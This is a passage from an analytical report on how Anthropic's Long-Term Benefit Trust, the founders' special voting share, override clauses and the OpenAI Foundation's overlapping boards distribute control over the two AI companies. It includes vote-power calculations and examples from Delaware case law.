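Liddell's entry is an inference because Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced his appointment in February. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed that the Trust had chosen Liddell, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a Trust appointee. The first reading seems better, because it would be odd for trustees who are supposed to be independent of management to give one of their seats to the company's president. The number of Trust appointees is the same under both readings.

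The public share sale, which closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), changed who elects the other three directors. The co-founders' company now has 50.1% of the votes for those seats. Once most of the co-founders have left and their special share has gone, the board will, according to KSL, split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Most large American companies have given up this system because it stops shareholders from replacing a whole board in one election.

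### The empty seat

Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, less than six weeks after the Trust gained its majority. The Trust still had not filled the seat on October 7, according to loops, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a replacement since. In late October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, put the Trust's share of the board at four of seven. That is the correct number of seats, but one of the four may still have been empty. In the registration statement it filed a few days later, Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which also refers to seats, whether or not they are filled.

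After Kreps left, the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had voted to delay a new model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken the tie and Anthropic would have released the model. If a fourth Trust-elected director had also voted for delay, the board would have delayed the model by four votes to three.

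The vacancy also made it easier for the Amodeis to win a vote. They need two more directors for a majority on a full board of seven, but they needed only one on a board of six, because Dario Amodei could break a three-three tie. If every director voted independently, his power on the Banzhaf index rose from one-seventh to one-third, since the tie-break worked like a second vote.

No public evidence suggests that the board ever split this way, and directors elected by the same body do not have to agree. The Trust could also have restored its majority at any time by electing someone. The gap would have mattered most in a sudden dispute that left the trustees no time to find a suitable person.

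### Who chooses the trustees and the Foundation's directors

If the Trust controls Anthropic's board, then who controls the Trust also matters. Anthropic's own board picked the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. Trustees serve one-year terms, and current trustees elect new ones.

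Morley and colleagues say that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. When the Trust added the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) likewise said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Under these descriptions, the company cannot veto a candidate. But a trustee who wanted someone the chief executive strongly disliked would have to persuade the other trustees to go ahead anyway, and that trustee's own term would end within a year.

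Other rules may apply, since the charter mentions a voting agreement that involves the Trust and could, for example, commit the Trust to choosing directors in a certain way. In early October, loops noted that neither the voting agreement nor the trust agreement was public.

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the other current trustees as Stubbs, the foreign policy expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was vacant. Cuéllar had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, so three people held the right to choose most of the board for about two months, until Stubbs joined.

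Cuéllar's move raises doubts about whether trustees are independent. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, as Anthropic emphasized when Bernanke joined, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Nothing suggests that such a hope affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee. A rule against hiring trustees for a few years after they leave would reduce the concern.

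Critics have also questioned whether the trustees know enough about the risks they are supposed to guard against. Kingston thought the Trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of people losing control of AI systems less well. He did note that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a "good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stubbs, who joined after Kingston wrote, is a scientist who has written about AI in research, but he is not an AI safety specialist either.

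The OpenAI Foundation has a simpler version of the same arrangement. OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit's first directors in 2015. Because the nonprofit has no shareholders, its current directors elect new ones, as at many hospitals and universities. Nobody outside the board can vote out a director, although an attorney general could go to court over a serious breach of duty.

### Where the power fails

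Directors chosen by the Trust or the Foundation can't simply follow its instructions, because the directors of a PBC have a legal duty to balance several interests. OpenAI's nonprofit used to have more direct authority. *Not For Private Gain* describes the nonprofit's position before the restructuring as "management-level control" of the business and calls the new powers a significant downgrade, even though the Foundation has a say over safety.

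Suppose Anthropic's trustees believed the company was about to release a dangerous model. They could not forbid the release, so they would have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they would have to remove some of them and find replacements willing to join in the middle of a dispute, and the new directors would then have to win a vote. The company could easily release the model before this process was finished. Threatening to remove directors might work faster, but only if the directors believed the trustees would do it.

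The trustees would also have to find out about the problem in time. Morley and colleagues write that the Trust can request any information reasonably appropriate to its purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also notify the Trust before certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Most decisions would not trigger a notice, so the trustees have to know what to ask about.

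Bilanz says the Trust can block important decisions. The published descriptions of the charter support this only indirectly. In those descriptions, the Trust gets a warning, and the directors it elected can then vote against the plan. A true veto would have to come from terms that were not public when the article appeared.

Finally, the people with the power have to be willing to use it. At OpenAI, most of the directors the Foundation could remove also sit on the Foundation's board, so they would be voting on their own seats. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not make its decision last. Anthropic's Trust has elected directors, but the only one known to have left resigned rather than being removed. Before the Trust had its majority, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders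 disliked. The majority partly answers that complaint, because the Trust can now fill most of the board with people investors would not have chosen. It is still unknown whether those directors would vote against both management and investors, and a large enough group of shareholders may be able to take the Trust's power away.

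## Founders' special votes and the clauses that can remove a trust

Since 2023, Anthropic has had an override clause, a rule that lets a specified majority of shareholders or others change or end the Trust's powers. In November 2026, its co-founders also received a special share with just over half of the general votes, so no majority of those votes is possible without them. The Trust's security therefore depends heavily on the seven co-founders, two of whom run the company.

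### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, describes five classes of common stock. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes | Public and earlier investors, including the co-founders |
| N | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google |
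| T | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no vote on general matters | None | The Trust |
| F | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other directors | None | A company whose members are the seven co-founders |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A business partner that holds them can't vote them, but can sell them as ordinary voting stock.

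Anthropic owns a fund that holds a large block of Class N shares. The company committed 5% of its shares to the fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), and the board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund may make large donations or pay groups of people directly. Because Class N shares have no votes, the fund gives management no extra voting power, however large it grows.

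### A single share with 50.1% of the votes

Until the public share sale, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. In August 2026, Weinberg and Pau of The Information reported that the company planned to change this. The following month, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the new structure. Palantir, a data analysis company, has a special class of stock that gives its three founders just under half of the votes.

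Anthropic justified the change by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, described the change as insulating the company's leaders from market forces. Both descriptions can be true, but the first is a judgment by people who benefit from the change.

The founders needed an unusual kind of share because they own so little of the company. Dario Amodei has only about 2%, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares and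 that the fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, so each co-founder has about 1.4%, slightly less than The Next Web's figure for Amodei, and all seven have about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the group with about 2%.

Founders of technology companies usually keep control through supervoting shares, which often have ten votes each. If founders own a fraction *x* of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founders' share of the votes is 10*x* / (1 + 9*x*). They need about 9% of the company (one-eleventh) to have half the votes. If Anthropic's founders held ten-vote shares, their present 10% would give them just over half the votes, but they would have only 17% after giving away most of their shares.

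Class F avoids this problem because its 50.1% stays the same however many other shares the founders own and however much new stock Anthropic issues. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each one would have half its former voting weight, and the founders' company would still have 50.1%. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

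General votes also cover mergers and charter changes, so the founders can block either. They can't push one through by themselves, because Delaware law requires the board to approve the proposal before shareholders vote. On a full board of seven, the founders would need support from at least one director elected by the Trust, even if the other three directors all agreed with them. Delaware law also gives a class of stock a separate vote on a charter change that would harm its special rights. The founders therefore cannot use their 50.1% to abolish the Class T share in an ordinary charter vote, and they need an override clause to remove the Trust's powers against its will.

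### How the seven founders decide

Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use all of the share's votes, and the other three cannot cast their portion the other way. Because the share carries 50.1% of the general votes, the four need no Class A votes to win. If each founder instead had a separate seventh of the 50.1%, four who agreed would have less than 29% of the general votes and would need about 43% of the Class A votes to win if the other three opposed them.

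The Banzhaf index can also measure power inside the founders' company. A founder is decisive when exactly three of the other six support a proposal, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can split, or about 31%. The seven founders have equal votes, so each has an internal index of one-seventh.

These figures assume that the founders decide independently. If the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei always voted together, they would need only two of the other five founders to win. They would be decisive in 20 of the 32 possible splits of those five, and their combined index would be one-third, compared with two-sevenths for two independent founders. Nothing published shows that they do vote as a pair.

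The number of votes needed falls as founders leave. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the requirement as a majority of the continuing founders, which gives these results:

| Founders remaining | Votes needed | Splits of the others in which a founder is decisive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| 6 | 4 | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| 5 | 3 | 6 of 16 (38%) |
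| 4 | 3 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Lichtenberg calculates that a co-founder could donate 98% of his or her shares and keep a say over Class F. With three founders left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the company's general votes, even after giving away that much.

If a majority cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favor a merger, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor, and the merger passes with 60% overall. Seven people voting yes or no can't deadlock unless someone abstains, but six can, so the first departure would make it more likely that the Class A holders decide a vote.

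Dario Amodei would have some additional influence in a deadlock between the founders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies, filed with Anthropic's registration statement, that let the chief executive vote shares belonging to charities. Those votes can't change anything while the founders agree, but they count toward the Class A result that decides a deadlock.

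The Class F share ends after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Class A holders would then decide general votes themselves, but the Trust would still elect a majority of the board, since the Class T share has no expiry date. The staggered board that KSL described would also slow any change in the other seats. If shareholders still elected three of seven directors and one of those seats came up each year, an investor who bought most of the Class A shares would need three annual elections to fill all three.

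Mowshowitz therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Judging by votes alone, that seems right, unless someone has used the override clause first.

### How the override clause has changed

When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it did not publish the size of the shareholder majority required by the override clause. Morley and colleagues, who designed the Trust, presented the clause as a protection for shareholders. They said the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience with the Trust and its technology became more powerful.

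Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, thought this left out the most important fact. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he pointed out that Anthropic cited the Trust as evidence that the company could put safety ahead of profit, even though shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it on terms that outsiders could not check. A 90% threshold would make an override almost impossible, but a 60% threshold might let a few large investors end the Trust the first time it cost them money. Even if nobody used the clause, trustees who expected to lose their power after a confrontation would have a reason to avoid one.

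In 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published the figures in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. There were two ways to approve a charter change that modified the Trust:

- Holders of a set portion of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock (an early investment round) and at least 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock all had to agree.
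- Alternatively, holders of at least 85% of all general votes had to agree, leaving out the Trust's own shares.

Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock, so an investor who had put billions of dollars into Anthropic in exchange for non-voting shares could not help override the Trust. The founders had a veto over the first route, and anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block the second. This part of the charter therefore protected the Trust fairly well against outside investors as long as the founders supported it, but much less well if the founders and the other investors agreed to remove the Trust.

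Stein-Perlman was only slightly reassured. The thresholds did not fit Anthropic's description of a supermajority that grew over time, and he suspected that the description might refer to the trust agreement, a separate document that was secret at the time. If so, shareholders could have had another way to override the Trust, with a different threshold. The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's charter, but it was never a complete account of the override.

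By September 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in the new version that would let other shareholders overrule the Trust. The new charter allowed the Trust's share to become ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement.

Anthropic made that agreement public in October by filing it with the registration statement. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Publication resolved Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy but not his concern about power, because the founders had meanwhile gained their special share. Under any rule that counts general votes in the ordinary way, outside investors have only 49.9%, so they can no longer reach a supermajority to override the Trust without the founders, even if they all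 agree. If an 85% rule applied to those votes, the founders would need just under 70% of the Class A votes to reach it.

### What founders and employees can do together

If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, then it is now mainly they who can end its powers, rather than the investors, as in 2023.

The employees' role depends on which matters Class E stock can vote on. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the planned employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI says that Class E votes on specified protections. Both accounts are compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, but neither mentions overruling the Trust.

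The employees' power depends on the form of their vote. If an override needs approval from both the founders' company and a majority of Class E, each can block it, so each has a Banzhaf index of one-half. If the employees instead break ties between the founders and the Trust, any two of the three can prevail, so each has an index of one-third, and the employees could protect the Trust by siding with it. Under either arrangement, the founders cannot override the Trust without the employees, and public shareholders have no say.

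This is a better safeguard than letting the founders act alone, because a founder who wanted to remove the Trust to release a dangerous model would have to persuade the people who built the model. Anthropic's staff know more about its models than almost any outsider, and many took the job because they cared about safety.

But employees are not independent of management, which hires, promotes and can dismiss them. Rijo reports that an employee who goes to work for a competitor loses the Class E stock. Someone who left for a rival in protest over safety would therefore lose the vote, while colleagues content with management would keep theirs. Many employees also own shares with economic rights. If the Trust delayed a profitable model, founders and employees would lose money but the trustees would not. Anthropic wanted trustees without a financial stake for this reason, but an override by founders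 and employees would return the decision to people who have one.

On Mowshowitz's reading, the Trust can choose most of the board unless the founders and employees unite against it. The Trust would still have an advantage in a short dispute, because its directors can act in a board meeting, while an override requires the founders to agree among themselves and then win over the staff. In a longer dispute, the founders would have the advantage, because the trustees have no similar way to take away the Class F share.

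### What Ben & Jerry's suggests about override clauses

Unilever's dispute with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's is an argument for giving someone the power to remove a trust. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would look after the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever in response. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local owner the next year, and the board objected and sued. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing David Stever, the ice cream maker's chief executive, for supporting its political activism.

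Fortune (2026) describes this as a "spectacular failure" and counts only two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have put a mission guardian above investors in a for-profit business. The article introduces *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter. Fried argues that such guardians can harm investors. A guardian has power over a business but no money in it, so it can impose large losses without losing anything itself, and its idea of the mission may differ from the one investors accepted when they bought their shares. On this view, Anthropic's override clause is an advantage because it gives a way out if the Trust behaves badly. Investors who know this may also provide money on better terms.

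One objection to an override clause is that it can defeat the purpose of having a guardian. Anthropic created the Trust for decisions in which the public interest conflicts with profit, and those are the decisions most likely to make shareholders want to remove it. A guardian that can act only when investors don't strongly object adds little to an ordinary board. Harm to investors is also a poor sign that a guardian has failed, since withholding a dangerous model would harm them too.

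Both arguments have some force, and the threshold determines which matters more. An 85% rule would let shareholders remove incompetent or corrupt trustees, since nearly everyone could agree on that, but unlike a simple majority rule, it would protect trustees who had made an unpopular decision with some support. If only the founders and employees can use the clause, it does little for public investors who fear another Ben & Jerry's, since they would have to rely on the founders to act for them. It also weakens the Trust against management, one of the groups the Trust exists to check. Fried's argument therefore supports the 2023 design, with its high threshold for shareholders, better than it supports the arrangement Mowshowitz describes.

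OpenAI's investors have weaker protection because they can remove some directors but cannot end the Foundation's right to appoint new ones.

### Companies with one dominant voter

Several of Anthropic's main competitors have a simpler structure, in which founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has more than 50% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg and Pau. Elon Musk has supervoting shares at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each.

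Special votes for founders have become common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among companies of all kinds, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't establish that founder control improves performance, because founders of unusually promising companies can demand more from investors, and those companies might have done well with any voting rules.

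At Meta, Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes by himself, so his Banzhaf index is 100% in elections for the whole board. A director who wanted to delay a model against his wishes would know that Zuckerberg could elect someone else. At Alphabet, neither founder has a majority alone. If Page and Brin disagreed, other shareholders would decide the vote, much as Class A holders would if Anthropic's founders deadlocked.

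Anthropic's founders have a more durable majority than Zuckerberg in one respect, because they can sell or donate most of their shares without losing votes. But their majority elects fewer directors. If all four Trust-elected seats were filled, those directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders' 50.1% would not stop them, because shareholders do not vote on that decision. Directors at Meta who dismissed Zuckerberg could not expect to keep their seats.

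## When the same people sit on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation can replace any director of OpenAI Group, but nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would vote on a replacement also sit on OpenAI Group's board. This board overlap doesn't reduce the Foundation's legal rights, but it makes the Foundation less likely to use them against the company's board.

### Who sits on each board

All eleven people in this table vote on the Foundation's board.

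| Director | Main position | Role on OpenAI Group's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI company | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician and former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director |
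| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Head of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Director |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist and chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Observer without a vote |
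| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Observer without a vote |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took their appointment as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is only an observer at the company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. On November 19, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still described him and Kolter as the separate directors.

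Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. As an adviser, he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

The restructuring agreements required a second director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, and Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before that deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the requirement as at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. The California Attorney General's memorandum instead promises that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. That could mean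 that someone who was already a director in October 2025 would give up a company seat. OpenAI's website also said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Instead, OpenAI appointed someone new, and every shared director stayed on both boards. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from October 2026, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though "just barely".

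### How far two separate directors can get

Suppose the Foundation's board needs six of its eleven votes to pass a decision, and everyone votes. Kolter and Christiano then need four of the nine shared directors to join them, while any six shared directors can pass a decision without either of them. Before Christiano joined, the board had ten members, and Kolter needed five of the nine shared directors.

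The Foundation can decide differently from the company's board only in narrow cases. Suppose OpenAI Group's nine directors approve a merger, Kolter and Christiano both oppose it, and each shared director votes the same way at both meetings.

| Vote on OpenAI Group's board | Votes against at the Foundation | Can the Foundation stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Yes |
| 6 to 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | No |
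| 7 to 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | No |

The two separate directors therefore matter only when the company's board splits five to four. If one of the shared directors had also given up their company seat, the Foundation would have had three separate directors and the company's board would have had eight members. The Foundation could then have stopped a merger that the company's board approved five to three.

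If the board voted on whether to dismiss Altman and he sat out, ten directors would remain and a majority would still be six, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other eight. These counts apply to decisions of the full board. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release without a vote of all eleven directors.

### One group in two meetings

When a parent's board and a company's board have different members, a bad decision has to get past two groups of people. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, or create most kinds of new shares with the right to vote for directors. But because the two boards overlap, nine people who had just decided in favor of a sale would then meet as the Foundation's board, with Kolter and Christiano, to decide whether to allow it. The Foundation's board could refuse only if several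 of those nine changed their minds.

The two bodies also share advisers. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's business signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. In a September review of the restructuring's first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. The campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. According to Inside Philanthropy, the Foundation was still looking for an executive director in mid-2026. Part-time directors with no staff of their own have to rely largely on information from the company's managers.

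Sharing directors has an advantage, because the nine routinely see the company's plans and accounts, while an outside board might not know what to ask for. Kolter gets much of this advantage without a company vote, since the memorandum entitles him to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and to receive the same information as the directors. It does not guarantee the same access to Christiano, the second separate director, so his role as an observer may depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

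### What the law asks of a shared director

The leading Delaware case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. They did not show the study to UOP's other directors, who agreed to $21. Delaware's supreme court held that the two men owed full loyalty to each company, and that sitting on Signal's board did not reduce their duty to UOP's shareholders. Signal had to show that both the process and the price were fair, and the court found the process unfair. The court suggested that the result might have been different if independent UOP directors had negotiated with Signal.

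A director also can't settle a conflict by deferring to whoever made the appointment. Morris James' *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company* quotes a 1987 Delaware decision that directors elected by a special class of shares owe that class no special duty. The law firm's example is Air Products' attempt to buy Airgas, a rival industrial gas company. Air Products got its nominees onto the Airgas board, but after taking advice and studying the business plan, they decided its offer was too low and voted to keep the defenses against the bid. OpenAI Group's directors are in a similar legal position toward the Foundation, whose Class N shares put them on the board.

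On safety and security matters, the restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so a director who sits on both boards has much the same legal duty on each. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it will still be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety, because neither organization's stated mission explicitly mentions it. Delaware's officials seem to read the mission more broadly, since they describe it as including the safe development of AI.

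The conflict remains when the charity and the company bargain over money. The company must supply the Foundation with the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much that is. This is a strong right, but most of the board members who would use it are also responsible for the company's costs.

The Foundation could lose a much larger sum under OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would be new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. At OpenAI's March 2026 value of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, every shareholder would bear part of the cost, and a Foundation with a 22% stake would lose about $9 billion. If the shares came from the Foundation, it would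 lose the whole $43 billion and the other investors would lose nothing.

*Weinberger* suggests having a committee of Kolter and Christiano negotiate such a question for the Foundation. Until September 2026 that committee would have had only one member. OpenAI Group has no known director who could negotiate for it in the same way.

### Safeguards and the meaning of "independent"

The agreements include rules to limit conflicts of interest. Shared directors must take yearly training on their duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the business helps explain what directors owe the charity. OpenAI must also have conflict of interest policies, and three committees of the company's board, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, may include only independent directors. Not For Private Gain found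 no public confirmation that the committees exist and no published details of the conflict policies.

These rules depend on which directors the company's board considers independent. Under the memorandum's standard, an independent director can't have compromising relationships but can sit on the Foundation's board, and so can end up supervising his or her own decisions. OpenAI has described every director on its website except Altman as independent, including Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi, whose firms have business links to OpenAI or its industry.

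OpenAI has separated roles before when a conflict was clear enough. Altman left the safety committee in 2024, a few months after announcing that he would lead it. Fortune (2024) reported that this seemed to be a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

### Directors' outside interests

Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors who were serving before Christiano joined:

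- Altman has invested in companies that supply or work with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer.
- Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's products.

All six sit on both boards. They make up two-thirds of the company's directors, and together they can carry a Foundation vote even if the other five directors there all oppose them.

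But the ties differ greatly in strength. A bank that pays for ChatGPT wants cheap and reliable products, and if a model were delayed, it would survive or switch to a competitor. Vélez and Vince have no obvious financial reason to favor a risky release. Taylor and D'Angelo depend more on OpenAI because their companies sell products built on its models.

Altman's interests are the most serious, because a supplier gains when OpenAI spends more. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, puts his stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Roughly $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, which has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. The page also reports that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras at the time of its $20 billion contract with OpenAI, about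 two months after the California memorandum.

The campaign calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes show a conflict of interest, but not that OpenAI overpaid or that the conflicted directors took part in the decision. Companies normally have a director in this position disclose the interest and leave the room. Outsiders cannot check whether that happened. A congressional committee and ten state attorneys general have raised questions about Altman's dealings.

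### The case for sharing directors

OpenAI says on its website that nearly all the Foundation's directors serve on both boards to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". Two boards with different members could give managers contradictory instructions, or spend months arguing while competitors moved ahead. Shared directors also bring their duty to the mission to the company's meetings, where most decisions take shape. A separate charity board might learn of a plan only when it was too late to change it easily.

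Taylor's main argument is financial. When he announced the restructuring, he wrote that the Foundation's stake becomes more valuable as the company succeeds and that the Foundation will spend the gains on philanthropy, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The Foundation owns 22% of a company worth $852 billion, so a 10% rise in the company's value adds about $19 billion to the Foundation's assets. In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

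Charitable foundations have long owned successful companies, especially in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but controls it with most of the votes, and spends its income on research and health projects. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies and found that those with foundation owners did at least as well as the rest, although economic theory suggests they should do badly because nobody at the top gets rich by making them efficient. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and other colleagues, found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Selection may explain part of this, since founders tend to leave a foundation a company that is already doing well.

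These findings support Taylor's view that a charity can own a thriving business, but they give less support to sharing directors. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies were more profitable when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management. They argued that distance helped the board judge the business as an outside investor would. All three studies measured business results, though, and a foundation that thinks like an investor may not be good at holding back a profitable but dangerous product.

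### The critics' reply

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board overlaps with its company's board far less than the OpenAI foundation's does, but it is not fully independent, as critics of OpenAI's overlap claimed to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In late 2025, most of Novo Nordisk's directors left after a disagreement with the foundation, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair. The episode is an example of a foundation replacing a company's board over a disagreement.

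Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation prefers the example of nonprofit health insurers in California. When they became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with boards separate from the insurers'. Those foundations could spend the money without worrying about the companies' interests, but they did not control the companies. If OpenAI had copied that model exactly, the OpenAI Foundation would have lost its power to appoint directors. A charity that had its own board and held the Class N shares would answer Bell's objection and keep that power.

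The stronger reply to Taylor is that the argument applies to grants but not to restraint. If a new model would make OpenAI more valuable but might endanger the public, the Foundation, like any other shareholder, has a financial interest in releasing it. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill thinks the final agreement protects the public better than earlier plans, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

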